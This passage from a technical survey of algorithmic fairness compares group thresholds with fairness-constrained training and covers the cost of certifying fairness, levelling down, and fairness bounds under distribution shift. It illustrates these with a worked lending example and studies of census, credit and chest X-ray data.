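Cruz and Hardt used frontiers to test whether elaborate fairness methods do better than separate thresholds. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows each. Five came from a US census survey, and their tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The sixth was a survey of medical care. They ran each census task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, for a total of 11 evaluation scenarios including the medical survey.

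Each scenario included 20 algorithms, each run with 50 random choices of settings. Four used no fairness method: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each of the other 16 used one of five fairness methods, including the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues.

Earlier comparisons made two errors. Some compared a corrected model with a gap of exactly zero against a constrained model with a small remaining gap, which favored the constrained model because its limit was looser. Others compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could perform better because its underlying model produced better scores.

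To remove the first error, Cruz and Hardt computed corrections for every tolerance. For the second, they invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and picks the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no fairness limit. Suppose a rival network has an accuracy of 81.0% at a parity gap of 0.05. The loan model has 79.8% after a correction to zero but 80.2% at a gap of 0.05, so comparing the two at the same gap cuts the rival's lead from 1.2 points to 0.8. If unprocessing raises the rival's accuracy to 81.6%, that is also 0.8 points above the loan model's uncorrected 80.8%, so the rival's better scores account for the whole remaining lead. The lender could take those scores and correct them to any tolerance.

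In each scenario, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models, chose the one that was most accurate on validation data, regardless of fairness, and corrected it to a range of equalized odds tolerances. On test data, the corrected model matched or beat every other model in all 11 scenarios, within 95% confidence intervals. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model.

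On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may benefit from the extra computing they use. But the benefit was in the accuracy of the scores, and thresholds applied to those scores could then produce any level of fairness.

Although the study included many models, it provides limited evidence about neural networks, because the winning model on every census task used gradient boosting. It shows that correcting boosted trees is at least as good as training a fair neural network, but a lender committed to a neural network faces a different choice. The medical survey, the smallest dataset, gave the widest confidence intervals, and its scores may also have been further from ideal. In the versions with two groups, the best model on two of the tasks had a gap below 0.01 before any correction,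 so those tasks were of little use for comparing the methods. The researchers did not test images or text.

### Neural networks on images and text

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, applied group thresholds to such data. They gave a network a second output that predicts the person's group, and subtracted a multiple of it from the score. This approximates a separate threshold for each group without requiring anyone to state their group. They chose the multiples on validation data, which avoids the problem of networks that memorize their training labels. These are their results for celebrity photographs, averaged over attributes whose appearance depends on gender:

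| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 0.264 |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 0.250 |
| Separate outputs for men and women | 85.6% | 0.065 |
| Group thresholds | 85.8% | 0.039 |

The method did less well on text. For hate speech on Twitter, the researchers required a gap between men and women of at most 0.05 on validation data, but the gap on test data was 0.085. This was still much lower than the 0.214 gap with ordinary training, and accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.5%. Using people's recorded gender instead of a guess didn't reliably help, so the researchers blame the small number of hateful posts in the data.

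*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a larger study but covers only images. It used over 10,000 GPU hours to compare 13 methods on seven datasets, tuning each method separately. Most did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary network. Group thresholds raised the equalized odds score from 86.8 to 99.3 out of 100 on photographs of skin lesions, but lowered it from 96.5 to 83.4 on a set of photographs of people. The study isn't a direct test of Cruz and Hardt's finding, because Tan and colleagues selected models for equal accuracy between groups instead of equalized odds.

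*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* supports enforcing fairness during training, warning that a network trained without a fairness constraint may not generalize well once a correction imposes one. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined constrained training with post-processing on tabular data, but the results generally fell between those of the two methods alone, so doing both may not help. For images, it is still unclear whether correcting the best network is always enough.

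### The extra cost of a certificate

A frontier shows the cost of *having* a small gap. Proving that the gap is small costs more, because the measured gap has to be below the tolerance by the statistical margin. Suppose the lender accepts a parity gap of 0.10 and certifies the model with Hoeffding's inequality, using 8,000 people from A and varying numbers from B:

| People from B | Margin | Largest measured gap that passes | Loss of accuracy (points) |
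|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | none | 0.100 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.121 | impossible | no model passes |

With 2,000 people from B, certification doubles the accuracy loss. With 200, the lender can't certify any model at this tolerance, even one that approves everyone. A tighter statistical method reduces the loss. For the first certificate in the table, the normal approximation would lower it from 0.58 to 0.41 points.

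The same margin also reduces accuracy more at stricter tolerances, because the frontier gets steeper as the gap approaches zero. At a tolerance of 0.05, a certificate based on 2,000 people from B adds 0.39 points to the accuracy loss instead of 0.29. These figures assume that the measured gap equals the true one. To have an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.10, the lender would need a true gap of about 0.04, which would lower accuracy by 0.65 points. The certification records also can't be used for training, which may lower accuracy further.

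Published frontiers nearly always plot measured gaps, but certified gaps can be much larger. For one of the FARE representations described earlier, the certified gap was 0.13 above the measured gap, so plotting the certified gap would move that representation's point by 0.13 without changing its accuracy.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) come closest to a certified frontier in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. Drawing a frontier by constrained training normally requires a separate network for each value of the penalty weight λ. They instead trained one network on many values of λ, which it takes as an extra input. Varying λ afterwards traces the whole curve with at most a tenth of the computing. They then used held-out data to put a confidence interval around the smallest gap achievable at a given accuracy. A model whose gap lies above the interval is probably less fair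 than it could be at that accuracy.

The intervals matter because the measured curve varies with the test sample. When Taufiq and colleagues measured the same network on two test samples from COMPAS, one curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%. Someone who thought the curves came from two methods would have wrongly preferred one. The intervals' guarantee covers only one point on the curve at a time, so a lender who picks the best of many points needs the correction for multiple tests.

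### The dispute over the trade-off

Some loss of accuracy is theoretically unavoidable. Wilms and Heitz derive the maximum accuracy that any training method can reach at each level of fairness. They also give an example in which constrained training arrived at group-specific thresholds without access to the protected attribute, which suggests that different methods approach the same maximum.

Experiments often find that the loss is small. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared credit models on 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe. The results use AUC and the ratio of the disadvantaged group's approval rate to that of the others:

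| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Giving some training records more weight raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. A lender moving from logistic regression to the adversarially trained model would improve both measures. But a ratio of 0.85 still leaves a gap, and closing the last part of a gap reduces accuracy the most.

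Small losses are compatible with the theory because only models that have reached the frontier must trade accuracy for fairness. Many models are below it and can become both fairer and more accurate. Delaney and colleagues sometimes found corrections that improved both, and they attribute most such gains to the difference between accuracy and the loss that training minimizes. In US discrimination lawsuits, a model below the frontier can count against the lender, because the lender could have met its goals with less inequality. Collecting features that predict repayment better raises the whole frontier.

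Accuracy itself may also be measured wrongly. Suppose, as before, that the lender's records wrongly list 120 of B's 600 repayers as non-repayers, and a fairness correction approves 100 of these 120. Measured accuracy falls by one percentage point because these approvals are mistakes according to the records, but true accuracy rises by one point because the loans are good. Cruz and Hardt cite research in which fairness constraints improved accuracy when labels were noisy. If the records are right, however, the loss of accuracy is real, and the lender can't tell from the records alone whether they are right.

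### Levelling down

A fairness method can shrink the gap between groups without making anyone better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticize fairness methods for levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Doctors could flag more Black patients for follow-up, though this would cause some false alarms. If a gap remains, the system could close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then more cancers would go undetected and no Black patient would benefit.

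Methods that maximize accuracy under a parity limit tend to lower the better-served group's rates while raising the other group's, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. A report that gives only the difference between the groups would not show that one group's rates had fallen.

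Enforcing fairness in image classifiers can reduce accuracy for every group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested several published methods on celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The methods narrowed the equal opportunity gap, but all of them reduced accuracy for the worse-served group, and all but one lowered the true positive rate. A network that has memorized its training labels makes no errors on the training data, so a fairness penalty has no gap in error rates to correct there. The gap on new photographs can still shrink if the network becomes less accurate, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in both groups.

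The benchmark by Tan and colleagues suggests that the problem persists. Across 90 combinations of method and dataset, both groups did worse than with ordinary training in 39 and better in 29. The most successful method, which randomly distorts the training images, wasn't designed for fairness. By the researchers' count, it improved results for both groups on all seven datasets, but the performance gap between the groups grew on five of them.

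Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-served group. Their method generates new training images by blending similar faces. With 10,000 training photographs, it raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. The equal opportunity gap widened from 0.232 to 0.250, so a designer looking only at the gap would have rejected the method. With four groups defined by sex and true label, and 160,000 photographs, the method raised the lowest group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. A trade-off can therefore return when the groups are defined more finely.

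### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group's rate to reach a certain level instead of requiring the rates to match. Lowering the rate of the better-served group then does nothing to meet the constraint. Using the same assumptions as before, the loan example gives:

| Rule | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
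| No constraint | 50% | 28% | 0.22 | 80.8% |
| Equal rates, highest accuracy | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0 | 79.8% |
| At least 45.6% in each group | 50% | 45.6% | 0.044 | 80.0% |
| At least 50% in each group | 50% | 50% | 0 | 79.6% |

A minimum approval rate of 45.6% gives group B as many loans as the parity rule does, takes none from group A, and is more accurate than that rule. Full equality without levelling down reduces accuracy the most, because the lender has to approve people in B with even lower scores. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern on the Adult dataset.

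Group thresholds can also reduce the accuracy lost when each group must meet a minimum rate. Delaney and colleagues required a true positive rate of at least 90% for both men and women on the celebrity photographs. An ordinary network with a single adjusted threshold was 77.6% accurate, compared with 81.8% for group thresholds.

Minimum rates don't remove every conflict. Under the parity rule in the example, A gets 352 fewer loans and B gets 352 more. If the lender has money for only 4,560 loans, B can get more only if A gets fewer. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses that are necessary to help another group, and consider levelling down defensible when it removes an unjustified advantage in access to something scarce. They reject levelling down in cancer screening, where detecting cancer in one patient doesn't prevent doctors from detecting it in another.

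Raising approval rates may also harm the people it is meant to help. Under the 50% minimum, 440 more people in B get loans, and about 280 of them would default. Wilms and Heitz point out that the usual fairness measures treat a positive decision as equally good for everyone who receives it. They let the designer assign different values to repaid and defaulted loans, and then they draw the frontier for those values.

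## Bounds that allow the population to change

A certificate from held-out data assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the lender's records. The strongest of the three promises drops this assumption and limits the gap in every population within some distance ρ of the original. Researchers have proved several such bounds, each for certain kinds of change. Before choosing one, a lender has to work out which changes threaten its fairness criterion.

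### Four kinds of shift

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, sorts distribution shifts by the part of the data that changes. Four kinds are enough to explain most of the bounds:

- **Demographic shift:** the groups' shares of the population change, but each group stays the same internally.
- **Label shift:** base rates change, but repayers in each group have the same mix of features as before, and so do non-repayers.
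- **Covariate shift:** some features become more or less common in a group, but people with the same features are as likely to repay as before.
- **Concept shift:** people with the same features become more or less likely to repay.

Demographic shift alone changes neither the demographic parity gap nor the equalized odds gap, because both compare rates computed separately for each group. If group B grew from 20% to 40% of applicants, the lender would still approve 28% of B and 50% of A. The exception is a group absent from the original data, for which the lender has no measured rate.

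Label shift can change the parity gap but not the equalized odds gap. A group's approval rate is

true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate),

and label shift changes only the base rate. If B's base rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50, its approval rate rises from 0.28 to 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.40. The parity gap then shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10. If the base rate falls to 0.10 instead, the gap grows to 0.34.

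Covariate shift can change both gaps. The loan model approves 28% of B. Of the applicants it approves, 75% would repay, compared with 12.5% of those it rejects. Suppose the features that lead to approval become rarer, so that the model approves only 20% of B, while these two repayment rates stay the same. B's base rate is then 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25, and its true positive rate falls to 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60.

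Concept shift doesn't change the model's decisions, so it can't change the parity gap, but it can change the true positive rate. If 20% of the rejected applicants in B would now repay, instead of 12.5%, the group has 708 repayers instead of 600. The model still approves only 420 of them, so the true positive rate falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

| Change | Approval rate in B | True positive rate in B | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
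|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| B doubles its share of applicants | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| B's base rate rises to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Features that lead to approval become rarer in B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| More of B's rejected applicants would repay | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The lender can't detect the last change from applications or decisions, because neither has changed. Its repayment records wouldn't help either, since they cover only people who got loans, and 75% of those people still repay. It would need new outcomes for people it normally rejects, which it could get, for example, by granting loans to a few of them at random.

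A change in the base rate isn't enough to identify the kind of shift that caused it. B's base rate changed in each of the last three rows, but the equalized odds gap stayed the same in only one of them. If a stronger economy helps borderline applicants repay, for example, the new repayers have lower scores than the old ones, and the true positive rate falls.

### Shifty

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of training algorithms for populations whose demographic proportions change. Such a shift can affect fairness because the attribute whose proportions change can differ from the protected attribute.

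Suppose 40% of each group lives in cities and the rest in the country, and the loan model's approval rates depend on where people live:

| | City | Country | Overall, 40% in cities | Overall, 20% in cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in A | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Approval rate in B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Parity gap | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

If the city share falls to 20%, the parity gap grows to 0.24, although the model treats city and country applicants as before. Shifty predicts this by reweighting the old records. Each city applicant gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and each country applicant gets a weight of 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. For a true positive rate, the weights use the city share among repayers instead.

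Shifty then follows the Seldonian procedure described earlier, but uses the reweighted gap instead of the measured one. A user who doesn't know the future proportions can give a range for each, and Shifty uses the worst proportions within those ranges.

The user therefore has to know which attribute will shift and roughly how far, and to assume that nothing else changes within each category. If the makeup of city applicants changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The version Giguere and colleagues tested also relies on Student's t-test, which is only approximate in small samples.

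The bound can be loose because Shifty bounds each group's rate separately. If the city share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, A's approval rate would be between 0.48 and 0.52, and B's between 0.24 and 0.32. Combining the highest rate for A with the lowest for B gives a gap of 0.28. But A's rate is highest when 60% of people live in cities and B's is lowest when 20% do, so the two can't occur together, and the gap can't exceed 0.24.

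The main experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used the Adult data, with race as the protected attribute and sex as the attribute that shifts. One sex made up 32% of the training population and 15% of the population after the shift. At every data size, Shifty broke the fairness limit after the shift in fewer than 5% of trials. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the limit before the shift but often broke it afterwards. In a second experiment, the user knew only that that sex's share would be between 16% and 66%. The researchers tested every model on the worst population in that range, and Shifty's guarantee still held.

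There were only 25 trials at each data size, so a method that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to 11%. Counting failures can also exaggerate the difference between methods. RFLearn, an earlier method for covariate shift, broke the parity limit in every trial of the first experiment, but exceeded the tolerance of 0.05 by only 0.0175 on average.

A large shift also makes the test harder to pass. In an experiment on the Brazilian student data, with sex as the protected attribute, one racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%, so each student in that group had a weight of about 50. By the usual rule for weighted samples, the data were then only as informative as an unweighted sample about a fifteenth the size. Under strict limits on error rates, Shifty usually returned no solution. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to the strict limits, but the extreme weights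 probably contributed.

Two teams repeated the experiments in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed that Shifty's models stayed fair but couldn't confirm that they did so without losing accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, also found no unfair models, even with a new dataset and a different classifier. Shifty's accuracy was about 3% lower than that of other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that Shifty stops returning "no solution found" as the training data grow.

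### Transfer bounds

Shifty trains a new model, but a lender may want to know how fair an existing model would be if the population changed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives upper bounds on a trained model's fairness gap after a shift, however the model was trained.

For label shift, let b_A and b_B be the largest changes in base rate that the lender considers possible in either direction. The parity gap after the shift is at most

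old gap + b_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Both differences are 0.60 in the loan example. If B's base rate can change by 0.20 and A's can't change, the bound is 0.22 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.34. The gap reaches exactly this value if B's base rate falls to 0.10.

The bound can be much too high because it ignores the direction of the changes. It is still 0.34 if B's base rate rises to 0.50, even though the gap then shrinks to 0.10. If a recession lowered both base rates by 0.05, both approval rates would fall by 0.03 and the gap would stay at 0.22, but the bound would be 0.28.

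The formula also implies a conflict between accuracy and stable parity. If a model approves repayers and non-repayers equally often, the difference between their approval rates is zero, so changes in base rates don't affect the model's parity gap. For a perfect predictor the difference is 1, so any change in a group's base rate changes that group's approval rate by the same amount.

For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues compare how common each combination of features is before and after. Let ω be the new frequency divided by the old one. Each group then adds

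√(approval rate × (1 − approval rate) × variance of ω)

to the possible parity gap. In the earlier example, applicants with features that lead to approval went from 28% to 20% of B, and the others from 72% to 80%. If ω is the same for everyone within each of these two sets, it is 0.71 for one and 1.11 for the other, with a variance of 0.032. The added term is √(0.28 × 0.72 × 0.032) = 0.08, exactly the amount by which the gap grew.

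The covariate bound is looser when features change in ways that don't affect decisions. Suppose half of the feature combinations in each group become 50% more common and the other half 50% less common. The variance is 0.25 in both groups, and the bound rises to 0.69. But if approved and rejected applicants had the same mix of growing and shrinking combinations, neither group's approval rate would change.

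Equal opportunity under covariate shift instead requires bounding each group's true positive rate and taking the largest difference the bounds allow. If group A's rate could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 and group B's from 0.60 to 0.80, the gap could be as large as 0.25.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. They trained linear classifiers to predict incomes above $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute and a separate threshold for each sex. In one test, they applied a model trained on one state's data to another state in the same year. In the other, they applied a state's 2014 model to its 2018 population.

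They first checked which kind of shift had occurred. Between states, features such as race and working hours differed far more than incomes did, so they used the covariate bound. Within a state over time, incomes changed more than the features did, so they used the label-shift bound. Neither bound's assumption held exactly.

The label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. The covariate bound on the parity gap was useful only for some choices of thresholds. The tests show that the bounds can be informative, but the researchers had data from both populations when they chose which bound to use. A lender in 2014 would have had to guess the kind and size of the coming shift.

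### Populations with equal base rates

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies an upper bound on a model's error, or another loss, in any population that is within distance ρ of the original and whose groups all have the same base rate. The paper considers only populations with equal base rates because a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds in them.

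The method divides people into cells by group and outcome. In the simpler version, the size of each cell can change but the people in it stay the same, so the model's error rate in each cell is fixed:

| Cell | Share of population | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A, would not repay | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B, would repay | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| B, would not repay | 0.14 | 0.10 |

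Kang and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. Its square is

1 − the sum over cells of √(old share × new share).

If A's new share is k and both groups have a base rate of r, the model's total error is

0.20 × k + (0.10 + 0.20 × r) × (1 − k).

The certificate is the largest value of this expression among all k and r that keep the distance within ρ. Kang and colleagues proved that finding it is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. The loan example gives these results:

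| ρ | B's share in the worst population | Base rate there | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | none | no certificate |
| 0.10 | 21% | 57% | 20.3% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 69% | 21.1% |
| 0.30 | 42% | 77% | 22.3% |

The model's current error is 19.2%. At a ρ of 0.05, there is no certificate because every population with equal base rates is more than 0.05 away. For example, the population in which B's base rate rises to 0.50 and nothing else changes is at a distance of 0.065.

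In this version the bound on error is tight, meaning that some allowed population reaches it. But it bounds total error, so a lender needs a further step to bound a fairness gap. Kang and colleagues proved that if the error rate in every cell is at most ε, then in a population with equal base rates the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are also at most ε. The highest error rate in the table is 0.30, so this result bounds both gaps at 0.30, although with these error rates both gaps are always 0.10.

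The certificate also does not cover the populations that should worry this lender most. If B's base rate falls to 0.10, the parity gap grows to 0.34, but no value of ρ covers this case because the base rates are even less equal than before.

A more general version lets the people within each cell change too. It uses the average and variance of the loss in each cell and requires the loss to have a known maximum. Its bound is looser because it relies on a cautious estimate of how much the loss in each cell could rise. Neither version uses the network's internal details, so the computation takes no longer for a large network than for a small one. Both can allow for sampling error by using confidence intervals for the shares and losses.

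To test the certificates, Kang and colleagues trained small networks on six datasets and generated 30,000 random populations with equal base rates for each dataset. When only the cell sizes changed, the highest loss on these populations was usually close to the certified loss. When the people within cells changed as well, the certified losses were further above the observed ones but still informative. Limiting how unequal the two groups' sizes could become made the bounds tighter.

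### The worst population within reach

In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) look for the largest fairness gap among all populations within a given Wasserstein distance of the sample. This distance measures how far people's features have to move to turn one population into another. The method assigns an infinite distance to any change of group or outcome, so the size of every cell stays fixed while the features of the people in it can change. It therefore covers changes in features that label shift rules out, but no changes in base rates.

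In the simplest version, each person can move by at most δ. To widen the parity gap in the loan example, an adversary would move rejected members of A across the threshold to approval and approved members of B across it to rejection. In the worst case, the gap grows by the share of A that the model narrowly rejects plus the share of B that it narrowly approves.

For simplicity, this example measures distance as the change in a person's score, although the method measures it in features. As in the earlier frontier example, each 0.01 of score near the threshold is assumed to cover 0.8% of each group. With a δ of 0.05, the adversary can move 4% of each group across the threshold, so the worst gap is 0.22 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.30.

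Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which adds the share of all people within δ of the threshold, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. Here, the simpler bound is 0.22 + 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.62, more than twice the exact answer. It gets looser as the minority group gets smaller.

Another version limits the average movement instead, so the adversary can move a few people far and leave the rest in place. The adversary starts with the people near the threshold, because they change the gap most for the distance they move. This is especially true in B, where each person changes the group's approval rate four times as much as in A.

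A small radius can allow a large change in fairness. If the radius is 0.001, meaning scores can move by at most 0.001 on average, the adversary can reject everyone in B with a score up to 0.60 and approve everyone in A with a score down to 0.475. This changes the decisions for 8% of B and 2% of A and raises the gap from 0.22 to 0.32. The increase in this example is proportional to the square root of the radius, so reducing the radius to a quarter only halves the increase.

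The auditor needs correct records of group and outcome, and must calculate each person's distance from the network's decision boundary separately for each record. Sorting the records is then enough to find the worst case.

To cover sampling error as well as a shift of size δ, the auditor needs a radius of about δ + α / √N, where N is the number of records. Ehyaei and colleagues proved that a suitable α exists, but α depends on the number of weights in the model, so it may be impractically large for a neural network.

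In their main experiment, they drew 1,000 applications from a home-equity credit dataset, trained a support vector machine, and repeated this 10,000 times. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case gap was usually larger than the model's gap on the full dataset. Because the samples all came from that dataset, the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a changed population.

### Guarantees without a radius

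Some methods don't require choosing a radius, but they give a different guarantee. In *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that Shifty's users have to know the future proportions or a range for them. Their method, FairSmooth, gives a bound that holds for every possible input, and therefore for any change in the population.

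FairSmooth trains one network for each group and averages their weights to get a single network for everyone. It also smooths each network by adding random noise to the weights and averaging the resulting outputs. Because of the smoothing, a small change in the weights can cause only a small change in the output. For two groups, the overall network's output for any person differs from that of the person's group network by at most

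d / (2 × √(2π) × σ), or about 0.2 × d / σ,

where d is the distance between the two groups' weights and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

This bound does not limit violations of demographic parity or equalized odds. Suppose the best network for group A approves 50% of that group and the best network for group B approves 28% of that group. An overall network that matched each perfectly on its own group would score zero on FairSmooth's measure but have a parity gap of 0.22.

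The bound may also be useless for large networks. If two networks have a million weights that each differ by 0.001, d is 1. A bound of 0.10 then requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2 to every weight, which is 2,000 times the difference in each weight. Noise that strong could erase most of what the network had learned. FairSmooth tries to avoid this by penalizing differences between the groups' weights during training, which keeps d small.

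Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use a changing population to define fairness itself. They ask how much the overall approval rate would change if the groups' shares changed and each group stayed the same internally. If π is B's share of applicants, the loan model's overall approval rate is

0.50 − 0.22 × π.

The overall approval rate is 0.456 at B's current share of 20%, and would be 0.39 if the groups were the same size. It falls linearly as B's share grows, from 0.50 when everyone belongs to A to 0.28 when everyone belongs to B. The parity gap, 0.22, is both the size of the slope and the largest possible change. The same is true of the equal opportunity gap for the true positive rate among all repayers, when B's share of repayers changes.

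A lender that limits the parity gap to 0.05 therefore knows that its overall approval rate can't change by more than 0.05, however the group proportions shift, which could help it plan its lending. But such a shift leaves the gap unchanged for any model, so the result adds no protection against changes in base rates, features or repayment behavior.

For training, Taturyan and colleagues replace the worst case with an average over many possible group shares and penalize the variance of the approval rate. If every value of π is equally likely, the variance for the loan model is 0.22² / 12 = 0.004. Their final model combines predictors trained on differently weighted data, and finding the best combination is a convex problem. They also bound how much the results can worsen on new data.

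### Choosing the radius

The same shift can have different sizes under different measures. If B's base rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the change is 0.20 in Chen and colleagues' label-shift bound and 0.065 in Hellinger distance. Under the Wasserstein audit it is infinite, because the audit doesn't allow base rates to change. A lender can't judge whether a radius of 0.10 is cautious until it has translated that number into recognizable changes, such as a rise in a group's base rate.

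The lender can choose a radius by looking at past changes. Suppose B's base rate has never changed by more than 0.05 in a year, and A's has barely changed. A radius of 0.05 for B would then cover next year if it resembles earlier ones, and the loan model's parity bound would be 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.25. The same approach works for other measures, using distances between past years or between branches. It fails when something happens that the past data don't include, such as a deep recession, so the lender may want to add a margin or use a bad year from another region.

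Alternatively, the lender can work backwards from its tolerance. Suppose a corrected model has a parity gap of 0.03, the tolerance is 0.05, and the difference between true and false positive rates in B is still 0.60. If A's base rate stays the same, B's can change by 0.02 / 0.60, or about 0.033, before the bound exceeds the tolerance. This calculation doesn't require a forecast, and it gives the lender a limit to check B's base rate against. But it has to start from the upper confidence bound on the gap, not the measured gap. With the 10,000 certification records from the earlier example, the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance even if neither base rate changes.

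Chen and colleagues point out that a lender that expects both features and base rates to change can't simply add the transfer bounds for covariate shift and label shift. The label-shift bound depends on the model's error rates after the features have changed, and covariate shift can alter those rates. In the earlier covariate example, the difference between B's true and false positive rates fell from 0.60 to 0.53, but another change in features could have raised it.

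## What happened to fairness when models met new populations

A lender that relies on a transfer bound has to guess which kind of shift will occur. Several research teams have instead trained models on data from one hospital or US state and measured the models' fairness gaps in others. The city of Amsterdam tried a corrected model on real welfare applications.

### Chest X-rays from six sources

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston. They trained each network to detect either one of three conditions (an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung) or the absence of any sign of disease. They compared groups by age, race, sex, and race and sex together, giving 16 combinations of task and attribute. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair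 Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has the same main results.

For each combination, the researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two give groups different weights, two use an adversary to remove information about the group, and one averages the network's parameters over the course of training. The gap is the difference between two groups in how often the network misses disease in people who have it, so it is an equal opportunity gap.

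In Boston, ordinary training produced a gap of 20 percentage points for enlarged hearts between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some of the fairness methods closed it with almost no loss of AUC.

The researchers then ran the networks on five other collections, which together hold almost 500,000 X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. In all 16 combinations, networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. In five combinations, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. In the other eight, a small gap in Boston was a reasonable sign of a small gap elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, and −0.50 for collapsed lungs with race and sex.

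These correlations compare networks with each other, so they can be high even if every network got worse. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models with a strong AUC where they were developed lost up to 24% of their specificity elsewhere. Specificity is the share of healthy people a model correctly clears.

Overcorrection is one way for a negative correlation to arise. Suppose a fairness method raises group B's true positive rate by the same amount wherever a bank uses the model. Without the method, A's rate is 0.10 higher than B's at the bank that trained the model, but only 0.02 higher at a second bank:

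| Correction | A's rate minus B's, first bank | A's rate minus B's, second bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Half | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Full | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Each step makes the model fairer at the first bank and less fair at the second. The X-ray study doesn't establish whether this caused the negative correlations it reports.

### Shift or noise in the X-ray results

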